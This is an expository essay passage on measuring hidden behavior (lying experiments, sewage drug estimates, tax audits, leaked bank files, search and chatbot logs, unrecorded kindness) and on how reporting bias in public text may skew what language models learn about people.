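People often cite the biologist Alfred Kinsey's reports on American sexual behavior as an example of how revealing that a hidden behavior is common can loosen norms against it. The reports showed that many supposedly rare practices were common, and sexual norms loosened in the following decades. Other changes in those decades may have had a larger effect, so researchers have used experiments with private dice rolls to test the idea more cleanly.

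Evidence for the first claim is mixed. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 people who had never taken part in their experiment to guess what participants had claimed. These people underestimated lying. Their guesses imply an average claim of 3.03 francs, well below the actual 3.52, and 29% of them expected the pattern that perfect honesty would produce. But for wallets containing $94, the public expected far more dishonesty than Cohn and colleagues found.

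To test the second claim, Diekmann and colleagues had 466 people roll a die for money twice. Between the two rolls, some saw the claims from the original Zurich experiment, some saw the claims from their own group, and the rest saw nothing. Claims rose by about 0.25 francs in both informed groups, which could be chance, and fell by 0.23 francs among the people who saw nothing. The difference between these changes, about half a franc, is statistically significant, but about half of it comes from the fall among the people who saw nothing, so the result supports Popitz only weakly.

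Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, suspected that the effect of learning how much others lie depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who thinks everybody lies might become more honest on learning that fewer people do. He put 240 people into groups of ten, and each person rolled a die twelve times in each of four paid rounds. Some guessed what the others in their group had claimed and then saw the figures actually claimed. Others made the same guesses but never saw those figures.

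Information raised lying only slightly overall, and the increase was not statistically significant. The results were very different when Rauhut separated people by their guesses.

| | Share lying, without information | Share lying, with information |
|---|---|---|
| People who guessed too low | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| People who guessed too high | 56.3% | 21.8% |

Informed participants were about twice as likely to lie as uninformed ones if they had underestimated others' lying, but less than half as likely if they had overestimated it. Rauhut concludes that telling people the truth can increase or reduce lying, depending on whether underestimating or overestimating it is more common.

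These figures compare different people rather than the same people before and after they learned the truth. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because Rauhut classified people by their guesses in each round, including those made after seeing the real figures. Liars tend to assume that others lie too, so without information the people who guess too high will include many liars. Information brings everyone's guesses closer to the truth, and whether a person's guess is then slightly too high or too low may be largely luck. The two groups would then contain similar shares of liars even if nobody had changed their behavior. The informed groups do have similar shares, at 25.6% and 21.8%, and lying hardly changed overall. Classifying people once, by their guesses before they received any information, would be a better test.

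Abeler and colleagues manipulated people's beliefs about others' behavior by having them read about imaginary results of a similar experiment. This shifted by more than 20 percentage points their estimates of how many others would make the higher-paying claim. People who expected more such claims were no more likely to make one themselves.

None of these experiments lasted long enough for a norm to wear away in the way Popitz had in mind, and no participant faced punishment. Outside the laboratory, exposing hidden violations can also bring heavier penalties and stronger disapproval. Rauhut gives the example of child abuse by Catholic priests, where exposure strengthened the norm against it.

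## Traces not meant for publication: sewage, tax audits, leaks, search and chatbot logs

Laboratory experiments detect only the kinds of cheating that a researcher can set up. In ordinary life, people unintentionally leave traces of what they do. Their bodies excrete the drugs they take, banks keep client lists, and search companies store the questions people type. Researchers can compare these traces with what people admit in surveys, but each kind of trace misses some conduct and can be misread.

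### How sewage becomes an estimate of drug use

When someone takes cocaine, the body turns part of it into a substance called benzoylecgonine, which leaves in urine. Researchers collect untreated sewage over 24 hours and measure the concentration of this residue. They then work backward to the amount of cocaine that people took:

cocaine per person per day = concentration × daily flow of sewage × correction factor ÷ population

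The correction factor allows for the part of each dose that leaves the body in other forms. McCulloch, Bergen-Cico and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of self-reported survey and wastewater-based epidemiology measures of cocaine use*, used a factor of 3.59. Suppose a treatment plant serves 100,000 people and receives 20 million liters a day, with 1,000 nanograms of residue in each liter. That is 20 grams of residue a day, which implies about 72 grams of cocaine, or 718 milligrams per 1,000 people. To convert this into doses, researchers must guess the size of a dose. McCulloch and colleagues assumed 30 to 70 milligrams, which would give 10 to 24 doses a day per 1,000 people.

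The European Union Drugs Agency's *Wastewater analysis and drugs* (2026) reports on 115 cities in 25 countries. Most of the cities took samples for one week between March and May 2025. In cities with data for both 2024 and 2025, cocaine residues rose by 22% and ketamine residues by 41%, while MDMA (ecstasy) fell by almost 16% and cannabis stayed about the same. More than three-quarters of the cities had more cocaine and MDMA in their sewage from Friday to Monday than in midweek. Cannabis use varied much less over the week.

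The agency publishes the amount of residue without correcting for how much of each drug the body excretes. Its figures can be used to compare cocaine use between cities, but not to compare cocaine use with cannabis use in the same city, because only a small percentage of cannabis leaves the body in the form that laboratories measure.

Sewage also doesn't show how many people take a drug. The Home Office's *Wastewater Analysis* (2026) estimates that people in England took 123,000 kilograms of cocaine, at street purity, in the year to July 2025. That is about 2.1 grams for each of England's roughly 58 million people, but it could mean that one person in 50 used an average of about two grams a week, or that one in 20 used an average of less than one. The total has a margin of error of 39,400 kilograms, mainly because excretion rates are uncertain and the tested sites cover only 28% of the population.

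Some drugs reach the sewer without being consumed, for instance when a dealer flushes them. The Home Office therefore discards sudden spikes in a drug when the substances the body makes from it don't rise too. Heroin is especially hard to measure because its distinctive residue breaks down in sewage. EUDA notes that laboratories have to look for morphine instead, which also comes from prescription drugs.

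### Do surveys and sewage agree?

*Estimating Community Drug Abuse by Wastewater Analysis* (Zuccato, Chiabrando and colleagues, 2008) compared the mix of drugs in local sewage with national figures on how many people used each drug. The two were broadly similar, except for amphetamine-type drugs. This gives some support to the national figures on the relative popularity of different drugs, but many users could still be lying. If users of every drug deny it at the same rate, a survey will still get the mix right, but its totals will all be too low.

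McCulloch and colleagues tried to compare sewage and survey estimates of drug use at an American university in spring 2021. They tested sewage from four dormitory sites while the university surveyed a random sample of students. Of the 762 respondents who lived on campus, one (0.13%) reported using cocaine several times a week. Assuming one dose per person per day, the sewage results implied that 0.12% of students were using it.

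That agreement is very weak evidence that the students were honest. With only one regular user in the sample, the 95% range for the survey figure runs from almost zero to about 0.7%. The survey figure also counts only regular users, while the sewage could include cocaine from any of the roughly 3% of students on campus who said they had used it during the semester. McCulloch and colleagues acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence. Their percentages for individual dormitory sites (0.06% to 0.3%) also appear to have been divided by population twice. Recalculating from the concentrations they report puts all four sites between 0.10% and 0.12%.

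Low participation is a problem even when people tell the truth. For *Methodological considerations for combining wastewater-based epidemiology with survey research* (2015), van Wel, Kinyua and colleagues asked the 29,083 residents of one community to report their drug use on a website and sampled the local sewage at the same time. Both sources matched known national trends, but only about 263 people, or 1% of residents, answered each week. A sewage sample covers everyone connected to the sewer, including people who never answer surveys.

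### Random tax audits

A tax agency can measure evasion by picking returns at random and examining them closely. Because the sample is random, the agency can use the results to estimate evasion among all taxpayers. Ordinary audits are a poor basis for this estimate because agencies aim them at returns that already look suspicious.

Random audits are the main source for estimates of the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2024) projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15% of the tax owed. This is still the latest official figure. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed the update it had planned for fall 2025.

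Taxpayers who understated what they owed account for $539 billion of the tax gap, and those who did not file on time account for $63 billion. The remaining $94 billion is tax that people reported but did not pay on time, so it isn't hidden. Without it, the gap is about 13% of the tax owed.

The IRS described voluntary compliance as steady at 85%. However, the most recent completed audits covered 2014 to 2016, and the agency largely assumed that people were still misreporting at the same rates, so its projection would mostly have missed any change in taxpayers' honesty between then and 2022.

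Taxpayers report income much more accurately when someone else also reports it. American employers report each worker's wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and Johnson says people report wages with 99% accuracy. They misreport about 55% of income that has little or no outside reporting, which includes some business, farm and rental income. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also finds that accuracy closely follows outside reporting, and that self-employed people account for the largest share of underreporting by individuals. Someone who relied on tax returns would see nearly all wages but less than half of this other income.

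This looks like a real-world version of the die-roll experiments, since the authorities can check one kind of income and mostly can't check the other. The comparison is less clean, though, because people who want to hide income may choose work that makes it easy. The 55% is also a share of money rather than of people, so a few large evaders could account for much of it. Some of it will be honest mistakes, since working out business expenses is harder than copying a number from a wage form.

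Random audits also fail to detect some evasion. The IRS says its projections do not fully cover foreign income, illegal activities or digital assets, among other things. This matters most for very rich people, who have more ways to hide money from examiners.

### A leak from a Swiss bank

In 2007 Hervé Falciani, an engineer at HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, copied the records of its 30,412 clients. He gave them to the French government, which shared them with other countries. Scandinavian tax authorities matched the clients they could identify to official tax and wealth records. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) analyzes the results. Owning a Swiss account is legal if the owner declares the income, but investigators in Denmark and Norway found that 90% to 95% of these account holders had not declared it.

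The final sample had 520 households. Alstadsæter and colleagues also studied 8,233 households in Norway and Sweden that had come forward under tax amnesties, which offered lower penalties to people who admitted hiding assets.

| Position in the wealth distribution | Had an unreported HSBC account | Used a tax amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| 90th to 95th percentile | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 0.07% | 2.83% |
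| 99.9th to 99.95th percentile | 0.38% | 8.16% |
| Richest 0.01% | 0.94% | 13.77% |

The richest 0.01% of Scandinavian households number only about 1,060, so the 0.94% is about ten of them. The amnesty data make the pattern more convincing because they include about 100 households in the top group and show the same steep rise.

Households with an HSBC account kept around 40% of their wealth in it, whether they were well off or extremely rich. Alstadsæter and colleagues combined these patterns with an existing estimate of the total wealth in tax havens and concluded that the richest 0.01% evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. Random audits had detected evasion of less than 5% of the tax owed in every wealth group.

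Random audits miss this evasion partly because a sample of 10,000 households would include, on average, only one from the richest 0.01%. Even when examiners audit such a household, they rarely have the resources to trace money through shell companies. The Law of Extremity fails here because the largest evaders are harder to detect than people who understate their income from a small business.

The 25% figure depends on HSBC's clients being typical of people with money offshore. Alstadsæter and colleagues found that the bank's foreign wealth came from roughly the same mix of countries as the foreign wealth in Swiss banks overall. The leak also did not come from a tax investigation, so nobody had selected the clients because they looked suspicious. Its main drawback is that researchers can't repeat it. They can study only the banks and law firms whose files happen to leak.

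### What people ask a search engine

Search records cover a wider range of private life than bank files do. *Everybody Lies* (2017), a book by the economist and former Google data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, collects many comparisons between what people search for and what they say openly.

Stephens-Davidowitz compared Facebook data with pornography searches to study how many American men are gay. The share of men on Facebook who said they were interested in men was about three times as high in California as in Mississippi. Yet gay male pornography made up roughly 5% of pornography searches in every state, with only small differences between more and less tolerant states. He inferred that tolerance mainly affects how many gay men are open about being gay, and that many in less tolerant states remain in the closet.

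Stephens-Davidowitz's paper *The Cost of Racial Animus on a Black Candidate* (2014) used the share of Google searches that contained racist language to measure prejudice in different parts of the United States. In areas where these searches were more common, Barack Obama did worse than the previous Democratic candidate's results would predict. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote by about four percentage points in both 2008 and 2012. Earlier research that measured prejudice with surveys had found little effect.

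Searches also differ from public posts. Common completions of "my husband is" included "the best" and "my best friend" on social media, and "gay" and "a jerk" on Google. "Amazing" was popular on both.

He also compares activities that differ in how dull they are, not in how much people hide them. Americans spend about six times as long washing dishes as playing golf, but they post about twice as many tweets about golf, so an hour of golf is about 12 times as likely to produce a tweet as an hour of washing dishes. A learner that inferred rewards from tweets, with β = 1, would overestimate the reward for golf relative to washing dishes by about 2.5.

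Sales records can provide a similar check. In surveys, American women's answers about sex and contraception implied that they used 1.1 billion condoms a year with men, while men's answers implied 1.6 billion. Stephens-Davidowitz found that stores sold fewer than 600 million. Free condoms from clinics would account for some of the gap between the survey answers and sales, but not for the gap between men's and women's answers.

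The main objection to search data is that people search for things they have not done. A woman who types "is my husband gay" is worried that he is, and she may be wrong. Stephens-Davidowitz counted about 700,000 American searches about self-induced abortion in 2015. Some came from people planning one, but others must have come from students, journalists and frightened people who never went through with one. One anxious person can also search for the same thing 20 times.

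Google Flu Trends showed how large this error can become. Google used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points to changes Google had made to its search engine, including suggesting more health-related searches. Alarming news coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. Researchers could detect the error because the government collected reports from doctors, but no such count exists for most private conduct.

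The objection is weaker when searching is part of the behavior. Someone who looks for pornography usually intends to watch it, so these searches are good evidence of what people watch. Searches for gay male pornography are weaker evidence of how many men are gay, because some women watch it and heavy viewers account for more of the searches. Comparisons between places are more reliable than estimates of totals if these biases are similar everywhere.

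### Conversations with chatbots

People often give a chatbot much more context than they give a search engine. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers gathered it by offering free access to people who agreed to share their data.

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues used GPT-4 to label a sample of 5,000 English-language WildChat conversations, at most one from each IP address. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. Another had stopped texting a girlfriend after she posted a video with another boy, and asked whether this was wrong.

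The 15% covers a broad list of sensitive topics, including hobbies, fan communities and job applications, so it does not measure how much shameful or illegal conduct people confess to chatbots. A request for an erotic story also reveals an interest rather than something the person has done. The researchers checked samples of GPT-4's labels by hand and found that an average of 87% were correct.

WildChat is an imperfect record of private conversation because its users had agreed that researchers could publish what they typed, which may have made some of them more careful. But the service required no account, so it may also have attracted people who wanted to make requests that could get them banned from ChatGPT. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

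ShareGPT, another public collection, consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared 1,000 random conversations each from WildChat and ShareGPT. Writing stories was the most common task in WildChat, while ShareGPT consisted mostly of explanations, looking up information and writing code. They think this is probably because people selected which conversations to share. The two groups of users may also have differed, but the result fits what one would expect if people are more willing to share code than stories they asked for in private.

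*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied a much larger part of WildChat: 573,453 English-language conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. An AI classifier found requests for fiction in 34% of them. It labeled 10% of all the conversations, and 27% of those involving fiction, as sexually explicit. When checked against the researchers' own labels for 300 conversations, the classifier had missed more explicit conversations than it had wrongly flagged. Correcting for both errors would raise the 10% to about 12%.

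Among users who requested fiction, the most active 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The most prolific started almost the same fan-fiction story thousands of times over several months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of conversations involving fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The lower figure is a better guide to what a typical user wanted, while the higher one describes the chatbot's overall use.

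### Why the companies report much lower figures

In studies published by OpenAI and Anthropic of their own chatbots, fiction and sex make up a much smaller share of use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) drew on about 4.5 million conversations.

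| Data | Type of use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, all conversations | Fiction | 34% |
| WildChat, one conversation per user | Fiction | 7.1% |
| WildChat, all conversations | Sexually explicit | 10% |
| ChatGPT, messages | Writing fiction | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT, messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
| Claude, conversations | Romantic or sexual role-play | Under 0.1% |

Heavy users explain much of the gap between WildChat and ChatGPT for fiction. Counting each WildChat user once cuts fiction's share to about a fifth of its original size. That is still about four times the combined ChatGPT figure for fiction, games and role-play, even though OpenAI did not limit its count to one message per person.

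The services also attract different people. WildChat was on Hugging Face, a site for people who build and share AI models, so its users were probably more technical than average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some lived in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable, and that others wanted to test the model's limits. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, many of whom used it for homework, recipes and emails.

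Each company's rules also affect the results. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play, and some people who want it will use services designed for erotica instead, so a low figure for Claude is weak evidence that few people want it.

The studies define their categories differently. Gupta and colleagues counted any request for imaginative or speculative content as fiction, including role-play and "what if" questions about existing characters. OpenAI gave each message a single main category, so a request to edit an erotic story could count as editing. Anthropic excluded story writing before it looked for emotional conversations, so its figure for sexual role-play leaves out most written erotica.

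Gupta and colleagues note that recent reports from both companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content, and they suspect the companies of not being forthright. Anthropic's figure for sexual role-play is a partial exception. The companies may simply have counted erotica under a broader category such as writing, but a reader of these reports would still learn almost nothing about how much erotica people request.

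OpenAI's sample also left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their chats used for training. These exclusions protect privacy, but people are probably more likely to delete a conversation or opt out if they have something to hide, so even a company's own count can miss some private, stigmatized or illegal behavior.

### Private records that companies hold

Chatbot logs contain material that is mostly missing from public text, including questions that people might be too embarrassed to ask a friend or a doctor. AI companies hold these logs and can often link one person's questions over many months. By July 2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. Companies can use many of these conversations to train their models, although whether they should is a separate ethical question.

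These records are still incomplete. People type what they want help with, so chatbot logs are more likely to include a question about a rash than an account of a theft that went smoothly. Some people confide in chatbots, while others worry about who might read the conversation. Mireshghallah and colleagues could not tell whether WildChat users thought they were talking to software, the company behind it or the researchers who collected the data.

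Outside researchers can rarely check what the companies report. They can't reclassify the conversations or restore the ones a company left out, so they rely on collections such as WildChat, where a few unusually active users can change the results by a factor of five.

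## Kind acts that go unrecorded

Police, tax inspectors and journalists uncover some of the misconduct people hide, but hardly anyone investigates good deeds that people haven't mentioned. In the lost-wallet experiments, many employees who never emailed the owner had kept the wallet safe, which hints at the kind of good behavior that can be missed. Researchers have found other unrecorded kindness by filming kitchens, watching security footage and recording snippets of people's weekends.

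### Small favors

Most kind acts are too small for anyone to write down. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues counted some of the smallest, such as passing a knife or flicking a switch that someone else couldn't reach, in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023). They analyzed about 41 hours of video of 363 people cooking, eating, doing housework or talking with family, friends and neighbors. The people spoke eight languages, including English, Polish, Lao, Siwu (from Ghana) and Murrinhpatha (from northern Australia). The researchers looked for moments when one adult signaled a need for immediate help, in words or by visibly struggling, and noted how the other person responded.

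Rossi and colleagues found 1,100 of these moments, or one every 2.3 minutes. In the 950 cases that ended in help, refusal or silence, people helped in 752 (79%), refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108. Relatives were no more likely to help than friends and neighbors. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average, possibly to cope with persistent demands for goods and services, but they rarely refused outright. Rossi and colleagues left out requests involving children, but Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, report that children also help reliably, though in different ways across cultures.

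A transcript of the same scenes would make people look less helpful than they were. In most of the languages, people usually helped without saying anything, whereas 73 of 75 refusals included words. The transcript would capture nearly every refusal, but it would not distinguish a request that someone granted silently from one that everyone ignored.

These favors took a few seconds and were between people who knew each other. The participants had also agreed to be filmed, although the researchers were mostly out of the room and saw no sign that the cameras changed anyone's behavior. The videos are strong evidence that people cooperate readily over small things, but they don't show whether people would do larger favors, such as lending a neighbor money.

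*Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) covered a wider range of good and bad behavior. Over one or two weekends, 186 adults wore a recorder that switched on for 30 to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes. They knew that researchers would study their daily behavior, but not that the researchers were interested in morality. The participants offered help or support in 16.2% of the recordings in which they spoke, complained in 7.8%, criticized someone in 4.6% and bragged in 0.3%.

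More than half of the wearers were women with breast cancer or their partners, who may have had more reason than most people to support each other. Among 73 healthy adults, the figure for help was 11.9%, still about twice the figure for complaining. These percentages exclude any help that made no sound, and they are rough because the people coding the recordings often disagreed about what counted as help.

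### Strangers who step into a fight

City crowds have a reputation for standing by, largely because of the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The press reported that 38 people watched for half an hour without helping, but later research has questioned that account. The case prompted experiments on the "bystander effect", in which a person is less likely to help when other people are present. A victim has more reason to care whether anyone helps than how likely each bystander is to help.

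Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, answered this with security footage from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. Camera operators had instructions to record every public conflict, from animated disagreements to serious violence. The researchers chose 219 clips in which they could follow the conflict clearly and no police or paramedics were present at the start. They counted a bystander as helping if that person comforted or treated the victim, or tried to calm the conflict, for instance by gesturing, blocking the way or pulling an aggressor back.

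At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of the conflicts. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. The likelihood of help did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people consider central Cape Town much less safe than the other two places.

Although victims usually got help, roughly three-quarters of the bystanders did nothing that the researchers counted. The clips had an average of 16.3 bystanders, of whom 3.8 stepped in. Some of the rest may have shouted at the fighters to stop, but the footage had no sound. Others may have held back because somebody was already helping. Even so, a learner that took the 90.9% as the chance that an individual will help would be badly wrong.

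Police files record bystanders helping less often than the cameras did. Philpot and colleagues cite one study of such files in which bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, and a later one in which they intervened in 73.8%. Officers may not write down everything that bystanders did. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) adds that the police may never hear about a conflict that bystanders have settled. If such unreported conflicts explained the whole gap between 73.8% and the 90.9% seen on camera, a conflict in which nobody helped would be about 3.5 times as likely to reach the files as one in which somebody did. This estimate is rough because the police study covered assaults, while the cameras also recorded arguments.

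The footage also has gaps. The cameras covered shopping streets and nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. An operator could easily miss a quarrel that a friend calmed within seconds. Street cameras cannot show how often anyone intervenes in violence at home.

### Good and bad deeds through the day

Cameras and recorders capture only what researchers can see or hear. To cover a wider range of conduct, *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) used experience sampling, which means asking people at random moments about their recent experience. The researchers signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and they decided for themselves what counted.

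The researchers received 13,240 responses, of which 2,029 (15.3%) described a moral act and 1,799 (13.6%) an immoral one. The acts ranged from giving a homeless person a sandwich to smoking in a car full of children. Good and bad acts were about equally common overall, but according to the news article *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), people were about three times as likely to report doing something moral as something immoral, and about 2.5 times as likely to report hearing about a bad deed as a good one.

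If both ratios were accurate and typical of people, a bad deed would generate about 7.5 times as many secondhand reports as a good one. A learner with β = 1 that relied on hearsay would underestimate the reward for good deeds relative to bad ones by about 2.0.

People were describing themselves and may have forgotten or concealed their own bad behavior, which would make the 7.5 too high. If they reported every good deed but only a third of their bad ones, they did equal numbers of each, and the ratio falls to 2.5, so hearsay would still exaggerate bad behavior. For the bias to disappear, people would have to have left out about 87% of their bad deeds. Participants also reported receiving moral acts more often than immoral ones, and they had less reason to flatter other people than themselves. But these reports may also undercount bad acts, because people usually know when they have received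 a favor but may not know when a colleague has lied to them.

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. Repeatedly asking people about moral events may lead them to search for examples and report too many. In their research, people guessed that about 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality, but only 4.7% of 50,961 snippets of recorded speech from 542 other people had moral content. This objection applies mainly to the total number of events and doesn't explain why good deeds were more common in what people did and bad deeds in what they heard about.

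Atari and colleagues also used a language model to classify 111,886 private Facebook posts by volunteers, and found moral content in 2.2% of them. Fairness and cheating accounted for 47.5% of this content, and care and harm for 31.4%. In the recorded conversations, care was the most common moral topic. In the events that Hofmann and colleagues collected, care and harm made up 50.6%, and fairness and unfairness 13.9%. The studies used different people and methods, but they suggest that injustice takes up a larger share of what people write than of daily life, and looking after each other a smaller share.

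### Why people keep quiet about kindness

Many favors, such as passing the salt, go unmentioned because mentioning them would be strange. Keeping track of favors can even harm a friendship. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) cites research in which people took offense when a friend repaid a kindness immediately, because it made the friendship seem transactional.

Religious teaching can also discourage people from talking about larger gifts. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers not to let the left hand know what the right hand is doing when they give to the poor. Islam also disapproves of giving for status. *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting* (Raihani, 2014) describes an experiment in which Muslim participants were more likely to give to charity, and gave more on average, when their donations were anonymous.

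People who publicize their generosity may find that others doubt their motives. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young ran 14 online experiments with 9,360 people for *Virtue Discounting* (2023). Participants read about a woman who had done generous things, such as donating blood, or fair things, such as dividing work evenly. They rated her as less virtuous if she had acted in public, largely because they thought her motives were less principled. The effect was stronger for generosity than for fairness. People who want to be well thought of therefore have some reason to let others find out about their good deeds by chance instead of announcing them.

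Generous people can also make others look bad by comparison. Raihani and Power describe a game in which players contributed money to a shared pot and could vote to expel someone. They expelled the most generous members as often as the worst free-riders. One player complained that a generous member "makes us all look bad." In similar games, outsiders who were not contributing rarely punished generous players, which supports the explanation that people resent the comparison. *Too Good to be Liked?* reports that people sometimes dislike very helpful individuals for the same reason, and because these individuals seem proud of being caring.

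It isn't clear how often such resentment matters outside games and imaginary scenarios. Raihani and Power also review much evidence from real communities that generous people receive more help from others. In the bias formula, V(a), the value of having others know about an act, can be positive for some kind acts and negative for others. People have most reason to publicize a good deed when it impresses others without embarrassing them.

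### Donors who hide their names

Researchers can use fundraising websites to count how often people decline credit for a gift. Raihani collected donations to 110 appeals on BMyCharity, a British site, between 2007 and 2013. Of 3,816 donations from individuals and families, 175 (4.6%) were anonymous. Donors were more likely to hide their names if their gift was in the lowest or highest quarter for that appeal. Raihani suggests that people conceal gifts that depart from the norm in either direction, so some anonymous donors were probably avoiding embarrassment over a small gift. The site always displayed the amount, so the data don't show how many donors would have hidden it instead of their names.

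Anonymity was much more common on GoFundMe. *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations* (Sisco and Weber, 2019) covers 558,067 donations on the site. Donors hid their names from the public in 21.1% of cases, though the recipient could still see who they were. The median anonymous gift was $35, compared with $50 for all gifts, but the average anonymous gift was about $87, compared with $79 overall. These figures are consistent with people hiding both unusually small and unusually large gifts, as they did on BMyCharity.

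Sisco and Weber also surveyed 305 GoFundMe donors, including 173 who had given anonymously. They asked the anonymous donors whether they had ever told anyone about the gift, and about every selfish motive the researchers could think of, such as feeling good about themselves. Only 11% answered no to every question. The test was strict, because a person can tell a spouse about a donation and still have made it for the recipient's sake. The result also depends on donors knowing their own motives and reporting them honestly.

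An anonymous donation on a fundraising page can still be counted because only the name is missing, so neither 4.6% nor 21.1% is an estimate of how much generosity is missing from the public record. University of Bristol researchers studied 70,000 donations to runners in the 2010 London Marathon and found that anonymous gifts even led later donors to give more than public gifts did. The generosity that goes entirely unrecorded includes cash slipped to a relative and loans that a friend quietly forgives. People who prefer to give that way may never visit a fundraising site.

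The same sites also show generosity that depends on an audience. Raihani and Smith's *Competitive helping in online giving* examines how donors respond to the gifts already visible on a page. PsyPost's *Men donate competitively on attractive women's fundraising webpages* reports that people gave about £10 more on average after seeing a large donation. Men gave a further £28 or so if another man had made the large donation and the fundraiser was an attractive woman. A learner trained only on these pages would miss private gifts and might overestimate how much the same donors would give in private.

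### Does public text make people look crueler than they are?

The direction of the error depends partly on whether people are writing about themselves or others. People writing about themselves have reason to leave out their bad behavior and include some of the good. News reports, court records and gossip are mostly about other people, and evidence from Hofmann and colleagues suggests that secondhand accounts overrepresent bad deeds. Public text contains both kinds of writing, and none of these studies measured the balance between them.

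Public text probably makes people's everyday conduct look worse than it is. People grant most small requests, and almost nobody writes about it, while rudeness and petty theft give someone a reason to complain. A language model that learned from such text could attribute worse motives to people than they usually have. But public text may understate serious harm done in private, because victims often don't report it. The model could then underestimate both how often people help each other and how often they hurt someone at home.

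Researchers have measured unrecorded kindness far less than unrecorded crime, and nobody has estimated the total. The American victim survey interviews about 240,000 people in a typical year, while Rossi and colleagues filmed 363 people and Hofmann and colleagues signaled 1,252. Psychologists have studied emergencies for half a century, but *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* notes that there is surprisingly little research on how bystanders intervene in real life. Researchers can also compare crime surveys with police records, but no agency counts kind acts.

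The total number of kind acts would depend heavily on the definition. A family cooking dinner may do dozens in an evening if passing a knife counts, but most people might do only a few a year if the act must involve a substantial sacrifice. Once researchers settled on a definition, they could ask a random sample of people what others had done for them, much as crime surveys ask victims. This would avoid asking people to praise themselves, but it would miss kind acts the recipient never discovered, such as a colleague quietly correcting their mistake.

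## What language models have learned about people from public text

Language models learn about people mostly by predicting text that somebody chose to publish, so the gaps described so far could carry over into what they learn about how people behave. Researchers have measured how skewed public text is and compared models' judgments of people with human ones, but they have rarely managed to trace a particular model error to a gap in the text.

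### Why writing overstates the unusual

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed the skew in public text, known as reporting bias, by looking up phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

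Those counts include novels, history and many reports of the same murder, and nobody knows how many hugs actually happen, so there is no real figure to compare them with. Crashes are a better test because there are official statistics on them.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
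| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

By this measure, a plane crash produces about 18,000 times as much writing as a car crash. The ratio is rough because people also write about crashes in other years and countries, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. One event can enter the record thousands of times, so for a learner that counts mentions, the bias formula would need the average number of mentions per act in place of the recording probability.

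Most of this skew comes from writers' judgments about what readers need or want to know, not from secrecy. Gordon and Van Durme trace it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people give only as much information as the listener needs. Writers mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They also favor what readers care about, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. Embarrassment may explain some of the counts. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. But winning is also more newsworthy, and word counts can't separate the two explanations.

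### Crime in the news

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares what Americans died from in 2023 with the causes of death mentioned in news articles. It covers causes responsible for 76% of deaths. According to Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025), heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths but only 4.1% of the *New York Times*' coverage of deaths. Homicide accounted for less than 1% of the deaths but 52% of Fox News's coverage.

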